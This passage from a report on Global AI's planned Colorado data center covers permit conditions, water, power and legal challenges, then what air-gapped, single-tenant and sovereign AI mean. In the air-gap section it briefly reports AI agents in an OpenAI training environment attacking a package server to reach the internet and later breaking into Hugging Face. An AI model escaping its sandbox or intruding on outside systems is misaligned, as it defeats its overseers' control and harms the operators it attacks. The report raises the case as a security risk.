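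The commissioners attached several conditions. Global AI must use closed-loop cooling, a requirement that James had tried and failed to make a general rule in April. It must also provide a decommissioning bond, a financial guarantee that pays for restoring the site if the company abandons it. The board had not settled the exact wording when it voted. It discussed requiring Global AI to return the building to its current condition, except for improvements that a later tenant could use.

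Noise could be the hardest condition to meet. A study in the April application found that chillers on the west side would need "significant noise mitigations" to avoid far exceeding 50 decibels at nearby homes and businesses. It also found that noise at the industrial property to the south might exceed the nighttime limit of 75 A-weighted decibels when the chillers ran at full power. Global AI later updated its noise analysis to comply with the ordinance.

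Foster told the commissioners that the data center would operate at around 65 decibels and exceed that only when using its emergency generators. The limit is 65 decibels on the C scale, so the site would have no margin if he was using that scale. If he meant the A scale, the C-scale reading would probably exceed the limit. Wilson also reported that the company must keep noise to the existing background level around the site, which could be stricter than the 65-decibel limit.

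### What the will-serve letter covers

Global AI told the commissioners that the local electricity provider, the Poudre Valley Rural Electric Association, a cooperative, was prepared to deliver 35 MW, and presented the cooperative's will-serve letter. If the first phase's 27.5 MW is critical IT load, overhead of 25% would bring the total to about 34 MW, and the letter would cover little beyond that phase. If 27.5 MW is the total for the site, Global AI would have 7.5 MW left for growth.

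Hugh Gottschalk, an attorney with Windsor Renewal, made three objections to the letter, including that it didn't estimate or allocate the power the site needed. If he's right, the letter doesn't promise the 35 MW, and the figure is the company's account of what the cooperative will do.

Gottschalk also said that the cooperative had committed to provide power for only three years. This would be a serious problem if the supply could stop after that, because customer contracts and loans for GPUs often last about five years. The limit would matter less if it only meant that Global AI had to connect within three years.

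His last objection was that the letter didn't describe how the electricity would reach the site. Neighboring businesses also warned that disputes involving the cooperative and arrangements between landowners could affect delivery. Commissioners Kevin Ross and Jason Maxey asked how Global AI could meet the county's requirements without secure access to power. Foster answered that the letter was enough. He seems to have been right about the rule, because the ordinance requires a will-serve letter but doesn't specify an amount of power, a delivery date or a route. The commissioners could therefore approve the project before these questions were resolved.

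Michael Cadigan, Global AI's chief operating officer, said at the hearing that the first data hall could be running by the end of 2026. That now looks very unlikely. The company would also need more money than it borrowed in August. At the cost per megawatt of Fluidstack's Lake Mariner site, 27.5 MW of critical IT load would cost about $1 billion, more than twice the loan, although reusing a building would save some of that.

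### Water and annexation

A closed-loop system cools machines by recirculating the same water, while many other systems let water evaporate. KUNC cited a World Resources Institute estimate that the biggest data centers use 5 million gallons of water a day. Closed loops avoid most of that use, but they usually need more electricity, and their chillers make noise.

Reports of the September hearing disagree about how much water Global AI needs to fill its system. Wilson gives 65,000 gallons and The Energy Mag gives 650,000, though both put the annual top-up at 6,500 gallons. The county's earlier estimates don't resolve the difference. Eisenbraun told KUNC that the company would use "100 some odd thousand gallons" but equated this with "a couple acre feet", which is about 650,000 gallons. In CBS News' *Northern Colorado's Weld County sees data and AI centers as major part*, he compared the project's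 annual use to one household's, and Snyder later compared it to two households'.

The size of the cooling system gives a better indication. A common rule of thumb for industrial cooling is 6 to 10 gallons of water in the loop for each ton of cooling, and a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts:

*27,500 kilowatts ÷ 3.5 ≈ 7,900 tons*

*7,900 tons × 6 to 10 gallons ≈ 47,000 to 79,000 gallons*

The lower figure is therefore more likely for the first phase. The higher one, 650,000 gallons, could be a decimal error, or it could include storage tanks or later phases. Even that is only about as much as one of the largest data centers uses in three hours, and Global AI would rarely need to refill the whole system.

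The site's total water use would include the top-up plus water for restrooms and any other equipment that needs it. Melinda Laituri, an emeritus professor of geography at Colorado State University, told The Collegian that she would question any of the estimates without seeing the data behind them. Her caution is reasonable given how much the county's own figures vary.

Global AI's more pressing problem is finding a long-term water supplier, because the county doesn't provide water. Greeley supplies the site under an earlier contract that runs only until March 2027. Greeley and Windsor have each offered to supply it after that if the property joins their municipality. In a letter in the spring, Windsor's mayor, Julie Cline, wrote that the town was "able and willing" to provide water if Global AI signed a pre-annexation agreement. Windsor says on its website that the letter isn't a formal agreement,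 according to Direct Message News.

Greeley's city council approved a pre-annexation agreement on 8 September, the day before the county's vote, and the two sides have 18 months to negotiate final terms. If they take until the deadline in March 2028, Global AI will need another source of water, or an extension of its current contract, for about a year. The plan also requires Greeley to annex the neighboring Great Western Industrial Park, and Windsor has asked for that annexation to be reconsidered.

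If Greeley or Windsor annexed the site, that city, rather than the county commissioners, would decide whether Global AI could expand beyond its first phase, because annexed land normally comes under city zoning rules.

### The petitions, the lawsuit and the second land purchase

A group called Protect Our Water and Energy Resources (POWER) responded to the permit with two petitions. Woodruff (2026) reported in *Weld County Citizens Collecting Signatures to Block Data Center* that the county clerk had approved both for circulation on 28 September. The first petition would let voters overturn the commissioners' approval of Global AI's project. The second would bar the county from issuing an occupancy permit to any data center that voters had not approved.

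Each petition needed 9,103 valid signatures within 45 days. If either succeeded, the commissioners would have to call a special election, to be held within 60 days. By 19 October, the petitioners had turned in "tens of thousands of signatures", according to *Citizen-led petitions target Weld, Greeley actions* (Heltzell, 2026). The margin may be small, because if the total was 20,000, split evenly, either petition would fail if the clerk rejected about 900 of its signatures. It's unclear whether the clerk has accepted the signatures or the commissioners have set an election date. There was also an effort, possibly for unrelated reasons, to recall four members of Greeley's city council, whose cooperation Global AI needs for its water.

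The permit may give Global AI some protection. Weld County's *Site Specific Notice* (2026) for another project states that conditional approval of this kind of permit creates a three-year vested property right. Such a right protects a developer from many later changes to the rules. Colorado law still allows voters to challenge the original approval, so the right wouldn't protect Global AI from the first petition. The second petition could lead to a court case over whether a new voting requirement can apply to a project the county has already approved. Annexation might avoid that requirement, since the county doesn't normally issue occupancy permits inside a city.

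Dunn (2026), in *Landowner alleges Weld County commissioners bent rules for data center project*, reported on 13 October that the owner of the adjacent industrial park had sued the commissioners, alleging that they manipulated county rules, ignored construction violations and improperly helped Global AI obtain approval.

Public information gives these claims mixed support. The county tightened its draft rules to require a public hearing for a light industrial site, which made approval harder for Global AI. Inspectors also issued citations, so the county as a whole didn't ignore the violations, though the commissioners may have given them too little weight. The unexplained change of hearing date is harder for the county to defend. Judges reviewing a permit usually ask whether officials followed the law and had some evidence for their decision, so the landowner could have won because of a procedural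 mistake even if the data center was a reasonable use of the site.

On 1 December, Heltzell reported that companies associated with Global AI had bought 431 acres near the site from Broe for $62 million, and that Broe was ending its opposition. The price was about $144,000 an acre, four times what Global AI had paid for its first 438 acres. Part of the difference may reflect the land's value for housing or industry, and part may have been paid to end the dispute. The purchase might also help with power and annexation if the land includes routes for electric lines or part of the industrial park. The $62 million equals 14% of the August loan, though it isn't known whether Global AI used borrowed money.

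Broe's change of position suggests that the lawsuit has ended or soon will, but no one has publicly confirmed a dismissal. The sale doesn't bind the petitioners. If the county holds a referendum and voters overturn the permit, Global AI will own 869 acres in Weld County but won't be allowed to run a data center there unless it gets a new permit from the county or from a city that annexes the land.

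## What "single-tenant" and "air-gapped" mean

Global AI will run the same Nvidia racks as many of its competitors, both in Endicott and, if voters let it keep its permit, in Colorado. Its main selling point is isolation. A single-tenant system serves only one customer, and an air-gapped system has no network connection to the internet or other outside systems. Providers can offer either one without the other. Rafay, for example, sells software that lets public agencies, banks and research labs share one air-gapped fleet of GPUs, while many neoclouds rent whole clusters to a single customer who reaches them over the internet.

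### The definitions

The standard American definition of an air gap comes from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security rules for the government's most sensitive computers. CNSS (2015) defines it as an interface between two systems that "are not connected physically" and where any logical connection "is not automated". In practice, data crosses an air gap only when a person moves it, for example on a portable drive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) repeats the CNSS definitions, but NIST's *Glossary* warns readers not to treat its entries as "official" for any particular industry. Companies are therefore fairly free to use the term loosely.

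The definition's literal wording would allow a radio link. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes a proposal by Ben Wilson to close this loophole by adding "or wirelessly". Some companies use the term much more broadly. IBM's *What is an air gap?* includes "logical" and "cloud" air gaps, which use software controls to separate machines that may still share a physical network. IBM describes these as more practical but less secure than a physical gap, and they wouldn't meet the committee's definition.

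"Single-tenant" is vaguer because it could mean that the customer has a server, a hall or a building to itself. In the full version of the February interview, Issa told theCUBE that some customers "demand to be the only customer in the whole data center". Presumably others accept less. Global AI's data center at Endicott occupies two buildings, so two customers could each have their own building. No customer is likely to have the whole campus. The Agency's *Phoenix Investors Tackling Challenges at former IBM Huron Campus* listed the military contractor BAE Systems as a tenant after Phoenix bought the property in 2021, with two energy companies due to move in.

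### How they differ from similar arrangements

Global AI's product is close to what NIST calls a private cloud, although Issa insists that the company is not a cloud. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) uses that term for infrastructure reserved for a single organization, even if another company owns it and runs it somewhere else. Issa could reply that NIST also expects cloud customers to obtain computing on demand, which Global AI's multiyear contracts don't offer. *Private Cloud* applies a stricter test, under which a customer that shares the data center with others has only a "virtual private cloud", but neither definition requires an air gap.

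A customer can also reserve physical servers in a cloud company's shared building. Nobody else's programs run on those servers, but the provider's network, storage and management software usually still serve other customers.

An encrypted connection, such as a virtual private network, scrambles data on its way between an office and a data center so that someone who taps the line can't read it. But the two ends are still connected, so an intruder who steals an employee's login can use the connection as the employee would.

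Confidential computing protects data while the processor is working on it. The hardware keeps the data encrypted in memory and holds the keys itself, so the operator's administrators can't easily read it even though they control the machine. Customers can also check that the right software is running before they send data. Recent Nvidia GPUs support confidential computing, but Global AI's December 2025 and March 2026 releases don't mention it.

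### Isolated services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Google Cloud's *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world* names three products with different degrees of isolation: Data Boundary, Dedicated and Air-Gapped. Data Boundary applies software rules to Google's ordinary public cloud. Air-Gapped runs on the customer's premises without an internet connection and includes Google's Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud*, Google can't shut Air-Gapped down remotely.

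Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for classified US government work. These regions are cut off from the public internet, but agencies share them and reach them over classified government networks, so they are neither single-tenant nor air-gapped from the agencies that use them. Microsoft also sells governments a much weaker option, which Introl's *Sovereign Cloud Requirements* describes as policies and encryption controls that keep data on Microsoft's Azure cloud within approved countries. These controls restrict where the data goes but don't disconnect any systems.

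Customers who want an isolated system in their own building can buy one from a hardware company. HPE's *Sovereign by Design* (2026) describes air-gapped versions of two of the company's private cloud products, one of them built for AI.

Global AI differs mostly in that it buys the hardware and houses it for the customer, who pays a running cost instead of making a large up-front investment. Its facilities hold very dense racks that most customers couldn't power or cool. That could appeal to a company that wants thousands of the newest GPUs to itself. A ministry that needs a few racks and a ready-made model would probably be better served by Google or HPE.

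### Which risks isolation reduces

The table's entries apply to a dedicated cluster and a true physical air gap. The table also includes confidential computing because it addresses some of the risks that the other two do not.

| Risk | Single tenancy | Air gap | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's software | Removes most of it | Doesn't separate customers inside the gap | Protects data in use |
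| Remote intrusion | Blocks attacks through a neighbor | Blocks attacks over a network | Limits what an intruder can read |
| The operator's own staff | Little effect | Makes it harder to send data out | Limits what staff can read |
| Faulty or tampered hardware | Little effect | Stops it from sending data over a network | Works only if the processor is sound |
| Loss of power | No effect | No effect | No effect |
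| A court order | No effect | Prevents only a remote shutdown | Limits what the operator can hand over |

The evidence for single tenancy is strong. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) tested 32 clusters from 25 providers and found cases where one customer could see information about others. In the worst case, one customer could run programs on another's system, which the researchers demonstrated using two accounts they controlled. The flaws exposed information about banks, universities and, in one case, a national intelligence agency. Many of these flaws were simple mistakes, and the providers have since fixed them or confirmed in writing that they had. The leading AI labs avoid much of this risk without an air gap by renting bare-metal clusters, which have no shared software layer from the provider, and generally limiting the operator to read-only access.

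An air gap mainly protects against remote intrusion. Trend Micro's *A Look at the Threats to Air-Gapped Systems* explains that malware spreading over the internet can't reach a disconnected machine, and that attackers can't send it commands. A determined spy can still bribe an employee, which most attackers would find easier, or read a screen from a distance. In 1985, the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck reproduced the contents of a computer screen from tens of meters away using $15 worth of equipment.

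Operators of large GPU clusters can't avoid the staff problem, because someone has to repair the machines. At McNulty's figure of roughly 9% a year, 7,000 GPUs would have about 630 failures a year, or 12 a week. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), written for industrial control systems, warns that people with improper physical access can steal data and hardware or intercept data undetected. A customer could reduce this risk by supplying its own guards and technicians, but that would make hiring Global AI less convenient.

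An air gap doesn't make faulty hardware any more reliable. A tampered chip couldn't send secrets over the internet, but it could still corrupt a calculation or stop working on a chosen date. Single tenancy might make a fault more damaging if the customer has all its machines in one place and no others to move its work to.

Power is the clearest exception to Global AI's March promise of "complete physical and operational separation across the entire stack". The Endicott data center shares a substation with the rest of the campus, so a substation outage could shut it down too unless it had enough backup power of its own.

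A court can order a company to hand over a disk or switch off a machine whether or not the machine is online. If only the customer holds the encryption keys, the operator may be able to hand over only encrypted data. AII's *Sovereignty Gap in Compute* (2026) treats customer-managed keys, an air-gapped facility and legal immunity from a foreign government as separate features a buyer might want. Of these, Global AI's releases promise only the air-gapped facility. Sovereignty also depends on which courts have power over the company, and an air gap does not change that.

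### Cases that test the definitions

Global AI describes its design as both "off-premises" and air-gapped, so customers need a way to use machines that may be hundreds of miles away. If data flows automatically over a cable between an office and the data center, there is no air gap between them. The two could still share a network that is air-gapped from the internet, but only if the office is offline too, and few companies could work that way. Without a connection to the data center, the customer's staff would have to go to the site, or couriers would have to carry data back and forth.

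Issa's account suggests that Global AI allows a network connection. When theCUBE's John Furrier described its data centers as trusted nodes in a customer's network, Issa replied, "Exactly." Issa also said that Global AI doesn't link its sites to one another, and that a customer with machines at two sites would "connect them at their hub". Such a system could be well protected, especially if it used a private line and strong encryption. But it would meet the CNSS definition of an air gap only if people moved data by hand, which doesn't sound like what Issa had in mind. By "air-gapped", the company probably means that its machines have no direct connection to the internet or to other customers.

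A truly air-gapped system can still receive updates that people carry in by hand, but these can also bring in malware. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably reached its target on USB drives. Operators can reduce the risk by scanning each drive on a separate machine and checking that the software comes from its publisher.

Automating the process removes the gap. Nanos and colleagues describe how AI agents in an OpenAI training environment got around a lack of internet access in May 2026. The environment could obtain software packages through an intermediary server, and the agents attacked that server to reach the internet. OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A customer who runs AI agents on isolated machines would have to consider attacks from inside as well as outside.

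Remote monitoring causes a similar problem. An operator wants to know at once if a pump fails, and a chip maker may want error reports from its GPUs. Two-way remote access would end the air gap. A data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, is a compromise. It could let temperature readings out while blocking incoming commands, though secrets could still leave with the readings. Issa told theCUBE that Global AI couldn't bring its machines into service without help from Nvidia and Supermicro, the server maker. It's unclear whether their engineers work on site or connect remotely, or whether they keep any access afterward.

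A model that answers the public can't be behind a true air gap unless a person checks and transfers every answer. Under NIST's definition, a system's *logical perimeter* includes everyone who receives its output without review by an appropriate authority, and the air gap is where that review happens. All the users of a public chatbot would therefore be inside the perimeter. A government could train a model in isolation and then carry a copy to a connected data center, but the copy might reveal some of its private training data.

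That possibility also weakens Issa's main argument for isolation. Issa told theCUBE that companies must keep their secrets away from public models because a model can't "unlearn" what it has learned. This is a good reason not to let another company train its models on the data, but a business can avoid that without an air gap by renting GPUs in an ordinary cloud, training its own model there and keeping the model to itself. Isolation makes the data and the model harder to steal, which matters most to customers with valuable secrets and capable enemies.

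### What isolation costs

A single-tenant customer pays for its machines even when they sit idle, because nobody else can use them. At the $3.26 per GPU-hour estimated earlier for a five-year contract with Global AI, a customer that used its GPUs half the time would pay $6.52 for each hour of use. Short-term rental at the late-November B300 price of $10.85 would be cheaper only if the GPUs were idle more than about 70% of the time. A company that trains models around the clock would waste little, but a ministry whose staff use a chatbot during office hours could waste most of what it pays for.

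Rafay's software lets tenants share an isolated fleet, which would reduce the waste, but Global AI's customers give up that saving to have the hardware to themselves.

Air gaps add labor and delay. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes users copying data to a removable device and carrying it to the other system. A new AI model is fairly easy to carry. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Checking and approving it could take much longer than carrying it. Large training datasets are harder to move, and an air gap would be impractical for a customer whose data changes every minute.

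Security fixes also arrive late. The NIST guide accepts that isolated systems may not need immediate patching, since attackers have fewer ways to reach them. But if an infected drive gets through, its malware may exploit flaws that were patched on connected systems months earlier.

### Evidence for Global AI's claims

Global AI has described its isolation in increasingly strong terms. It called the design "ultra-secure" in its December 2025 release and added "compliant" in the March release, without naming the rules or standards it complied with. In August, according to Autobound (2026), the company wrote that its infrastructure was for "the world's most sensitive workloads".

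Neither the December nor the March release mentions a security certification, a government accreditation or an independent audit, and none is publicly known. The only public evidence that Global AI's data centers are air-gapped is therefore the company's own claim. Customers may have seen more evidence, since providers often share audit reports privately. A government that used the site for secret work might also forbid the company to disclose that the site had been approved.

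Competitors publish at least some evidence. Fluidstack lists an ISO 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type 2 report and a penetration test from October 2024, and offers the documents on request. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, while a SOC 2 report gives an outside auditor's findings on a service provider's controls. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* reported that the weakest companies in SemiAnalysis's 2025 rating lacked "even basic security certifications", with these two as the examples. A company that hopes to hold state secrets would normally be expected to have both, and probably much more.

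Even so, these certificates wouldn't confirm an air gap. The Danish operator DCAI earned its ISO 27001 certificate after an independent firm audited its security processes, policies and controls. A data center with an internet connection can pass such an audit. To confirm an air gap at Endicott, an inspector would have to trace the cables, look for wireless equipment and find out how the customers and Nvidia's engineers reach the machines.

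## What "sovereign AI" means and whether the label fits

Global AI used the word "sovereign" repeatedly in its December 2025 release without defining it. Whether a customer at its Endicott site has "sovereign AI" depends on whether the term means only control over the machines or also protection from other countries' laws and suppliers. Even if the site's air gap were confirmed, a judge could order Global AI to give access to the building.

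### Where the term came from and how definitions differ

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, did a lot to popularize the term. He told a conference in Paris in November 2023 that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI", and made similar remarks at a government summit in Dubai soon afterward. In a Stanford policy brief, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) call Nvidia a main beneficiary of the idea. Sovereign AI reportedly accounts for about $30 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or 14%. Nvidia is also Global AI's supplier and apparently its shareholder, so both companies benefit if a customer can be considered sovereign just by buying Nvidia racks.

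Most definitions require more than that, though they differ on what. In *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts a project only if a government backs it for reasons of national strategy and there is substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) places less emphasis on location. It defines AI sovereignty as an economy's ability to shape, deploy and govern AI according to its own values while keeping strategic and operational control. A country could meet this definition with computers abroad, as long as its own law governed them and it could enforce its rights. Meinhardt and colleagues similarly describe sovereignty as a state's capacity to make independent decisions about AI, which it can have to varying degrees.

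In Europe, much of the argument is about who operates a service and which courts can give that operator orders. France's strictest cloud security standard, SecNumCloud, keeps data under European jurisdiction. Two French companies, S3NS and Bleu, have sought to qualify while using technology from Google and Microsoft, so that the operator falls under European law even though the software is American.

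Other companies start with the chip supply. France's SiPearl designs processors so that Europe can have its own, and Japan's Rapidus is trying to manufacture advanced chips domestically. This is the most demanding approach, because a country that controls its data centers and laws may still be unable to replace a broken GPU.

CNAS finds that most countries want to be able to run, modify and govern AI models at home without depending on a foreign company's online service or license. OpenAI adapts its models to local languages for governments and often helps arrange local data centers, but it gives them less control than this because they can't inspect or change the underlying model.

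Global AI uses "sovereign" in a sense closest to control over operations. Pulse 2.0 describes the company's target customers as governments and enterprises that want control over "their data, infrastructure and operations". This description leaves out control over the law, the chip supply and the models, although a customer with its own machines can run any model it likes. It also includes businesses, while the CNAS, World Economic Forum and Stanford definitions concern states or national economies. For a business, "sovereign" mostly means "private", since a bank, for example, can keep its secrets from competitors but can't exempt itself from the law of the country where it operates.

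### What the CNAS index found

CNAS built its index from public information and dates each project by its announcement. It published the index in April 2026 and updated it in August, when the index covered 185 projects. Infrastructure such as data centers and supercomputers made up 59% of them, models 32% and data projects 9%.

Of the more than 170 infrastructure and model projects, more than three-fifths disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all the projects have a disclosed American partner. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects, which works out to around 49.

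These numbers probably understate the dependence, because the index counts only the partners that projects disclose. For example, it lists only Korean partners for A.X K1, a Korean language model developed by a group led by SK Telecom with government funding. But SK Telecom trained the model on as many as 1,536 GPUs from Nvidia, an American company.

However, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August, and such projects made up about half of those added since January. It's hard to tell from these figures whether governments are finding more domestic suppliers or just naming fewer foreign ones.

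The index's spending figures are less reliable because they combine money governments have already spent with plans they have only announced. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed total, and some of that money goes to American companies. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion sovereign cloud, for example, runs on Oracle's cloud technology and more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs.

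Global AI's own sites would probably not qualify for the index, because no government is publicly known to have invested in them. HUMAIN has state owners, but computers in New York or Colorado aren't domestic to Saudi Arabia.

### From isolation to sovereignty

Global AI has never set out a formal argument for its label, but its marketing depends on one. The December release recommends the company's air-gapped design to organizations that need "maximum control over their data", and Issa called such systems the foundation for a decade of "technological independence". The reasoning seems to be:

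1. An organization can control its AI only if its machines are isolated from other people's.
2. A dedicated, air-gapped site isolates them.
3. So a customer at such a site has sovereign AI.

Singapore is a good counterexample to the first premise. More than 70% of its eligible government systems run on commercial clouds, according to the World Economic Forum, and the government relies on legal and technical safeguards to keep control of them. Global AI could answer that its customers have unusually sensitive work, and even Singapore keeps some sensitive computing at a national supercomputing center. The premise is reasonable if limited to that sort of work, but the market for it is much smaller than the market of all governments that want sovereign AI.

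The second premise is true if the air gap is real, which Global AI has not yet shown. Meinhardt and colleagues raise similar doubts about the "air-gapped" services of the big American cloud companies. They note that many European defense agencies may still be exposed to a "kill switch" because their systems are closely tied to American providers. Global AI's customers might be less exposed, since they could run their own software on the machines instead of a hyperscaler's.

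The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. Under the first premise, control requires isolation, but the conclusion follows only if isolation is enough for control. An isolated machine still needs electricity, repairs and a building that stays open, and at Endicott someone other than the customer provides all three.

This matters more for Global AI than for a company that installs isolated systems on the customer's premises. Google's staff, for example, would need physical access to the customer's guarded site to switch off Google's air-gapped product. The operator of a Global AI site already has that access and could shut down the system by turning off the cooling.

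One argument for the label is that customers can own their machines, as Issa suggested HUMAIN would. Ownership would help in some disputes. For example, if Global AI defaulted on its loan, its lenders would have a much weaker claim to racks a customer owned. A customer that only rents could ask the lenders for a non-disturbance agreement, a promise to honor its contract if they take over the site. Neither protection would stop a court or a government from intervening, and it isn't known whether Global AI's customers have either one.

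### The CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act of 2018 (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data) is the American law that comes up most often in this debate. It grew out of a dispute in which Microsoft argued that a federal warrant couldn't reach emails it stored in Ireland. Congress settled the question by requiring providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they keep it.

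Under the act, officials still need a warrant, a court order or a subpoena to get data from a provider, and for the contents of messages and files they generally need a warrant from a judge. But a court can forbid the provider to tell its customer about the demand, so a foreign government might not find out in time to object. A provider can ask a court to cancel a demand that conflicts with foreign law, but the act's own procedure for this covers only countries that have signed a special agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia were the first two to sign.

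The CLOUD Act is less important than it sounds for a customer at Endicott, because the data is already in the United States and an ordinary search warrant can reach a building in New York no matter who runs it. Global AI might be able to argue that the act doesn't apply to it, because the underlying statute covers companies that offer storage or processing to the public over a communications system, and Global AI says it serves a few dedicated customers on disconnected machines. Even if that argument succeeded, investigators could still use a warrant to search the building.

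A foreign customer is therefore more exposed to American authorities at Endicott than it would be with an American provider in its own country, where those authorities would have to go through the provider. At Endicott they can go through Global AI or directly to the machines.

The best defense is for the customer to hold its own encryption keys and use confidential computing, though neither would keep the service running.

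### Chip export controls and the rule of November 2026

Export controls give the US government power over the hardware. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license to send advanced AI chips to certain countries. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, these controls badly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

For some buyers, the license requirement depends on the company's home country as well as the chips' destination. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a license even for a data center in a country that could otherwise import the chips freely. "D:5" is the U.S. government's list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China.

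The rules have also changed quickly. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration said in May that it wouldn't enforce it, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. A government planning a five-year project around American chips can't assume today's rules will last that long.

The same November rule also restricted remote access to GPUs, which Chinese companies had been renting in other countries because they couldn't import them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed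 multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with.

That is a low limit for modern hardware. Issa told SiliconANGLE that each GB300 rack performs an exaflop, or a million trillion operations a second. Assuming that this refers to 4-bit numbers, the usual basis for such claims:

*1,000,000 trillion operations per second × 4 bits = 4,000,000 units per rack*

*12,000,000 ÷ 4,000,000 = 3 racks*

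Global AI's Endicott deployment has about 97 racks, more than 30 times the computing that would trigger the rule, but the rule doesn't appear to affect the customers Global AI is known to want. HUMAIN is Saudi, and Saudi Arabia isn't on the arms embargo list. The rule also wouldn't apply to a US agency or a typical European government.

The rule also seems not to cover data centers in the United States. It applies to exports, reexports and "in-country" transfers, and an in-country transfer in US export law normally means a change of user or purpose within a foreign country. BIS (2026) described its target as "data centers in third countries". But Morrison Foerster calls the control worldwide, so a careful operator would still check before renting racks to a company with a Chinese parent. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could revise the rule.

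These controls have long excluded renting computing inside the United States. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing over a network wasn't an export. BIS confirmed that position in 2014, and the November rule only narrows it. HUMAIN can therefore probably use GPUs in New York from Riyadh without a license, although sending the same GPUs to Riyadh would require one.

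A bill passed by the House of Representatives may change that by giving BIS authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled hardware, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS might not then require licenses for Saudi companies, but if it did, HUMAIN would lose one of its main reasons for renting in America.

### Three possible customers

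The table compares an American customer, a European state and HUMAIN at the same Global AI site. It assumes that Global AI operates the building, whoever owns the machines.

| Customer | Who could demand the data | Who could stop the service | Who could block the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agency or company | American courts and, for an agency, Congress | Global AI, its lenders, the utility or American authorities | No export license needed at home, but the chips are made mostly in Taiwan |
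| HUMAIN | American courts, and the Saudi government through HUMAIN itself | The same parties, plus the US president through sanctions | BIS, if HUMAIN wanted to move the machines to Saudi Arabia or if Congress extended the controls |
| European state | American courts, and its own courts | The same as for HUMAIN | Probably nobody under the current rules, though BIS could change them |

The label fits a US federal agency best. The courts and officials who could interfere with the site belong to the agency's own government, and the agency needs no export license. It still depends on Global AI and the local utility, but it could address this by keeping a second system elsewhere. Its dependence on foreign factories is harder to avoid. According to the World Economic Forum, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures more than 90% of advanced GPUs, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines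 that print the most advanced chips. CNAS concludes that no country, including the United States, can fully control everything that advanced AI requires.

An American company has the same suppliers but a different relationship with the state. Investigators could subpoena it directly, even if it had its own data center. Global AI gives it better protection from competitors, hackers and other cloud customers. Those are good reasons to buy isolation, but the company has no sovereignty to protect.

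The U.S. location helps HUMAIN get new GPUs, and HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, praised the "reliable, U.S.-based infrastructure" in the December release. But the location puts the company's data within reach of the American government as well as the Saudi one. American officials could use a criminal warrant, or ask the secret court that handles foreign intelligence cases to approve a search. That court can authorize searches aimed at a "foreign power", and the legal definition includes companies that a foreign government directs and controls. The Saudi state, as HUMAIN's majority owner, could tell the company to hand the data over. Any businesses that rented the capacity from HUMAIN would be exposed to both governments too.

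The US president could also cut off the service. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare a national emergency, freeze foreign property and forbid American companies to deal with its owner. That seems unlikely while relations between Washington and Riyadh are good. If they soured, HUMAIN could be left with racks worth hundreds of millions of dollars that it couldn't use in New York or move to Saudi Arabia.

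A European state would have the weakest reason to choose the site. Most European countries can import Nvidia chips without a license, so they don't need to go to New York for them. Under European data protection law, a foreign court's order alone isn't sufficient grounds for handing over personal data, but an American judge isn't bound by that law. The state could claim immunity for its property, but the claim might fail because immunity has exceptions and a rented data center doesn't have an embassy's legal protections.

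It would also have better choices nearby. S3NS and Bleu offer American cloud technology under French operators. Amazon owns its European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries, so its legal protection is weaker, but its staff and machines are all in the European Union. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their European services, and Global AI isn't known to have made a similar promise. Meinhardt and colleagues take the two companies' promise as an implicit admission that American law still applies to those services.

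### The case for partial control

This standard is arguably too strict, because if sovereignty required control over every law, chip and power line, nobody would have it and the word would be useless. CNAS argues that for most economies sovereign AI means "managing rather than eliminating dependencies". A government chooses the parts it most needs to control and accepts foreign suppliers for the rest. Meinhardt and colleagues likewise advise governments to expand their choices without losing access to the best technology.

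This is a good argument for buying some of what Global AI sells. HUMAIN may reasonably prefer 100 MW in America under American law to 100 MW in Riyadh two years later, particularly if it has other machines at home. A small country could train a model on public data at a foreign site and bring the finished model back. If the site closed, the country would lose money and time, but its public services would keep running.

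It is a weaker argument for calling the arrangement sovereign. Managing a dependency means being able to cope if the supplier refuses service. That depends mostly on what other computing capacity the customer has, which Global AI can't determine from the design of its building. A rack in New York could be a sensible supplement for a government with its own data centers, but a serious weakness for one without them.

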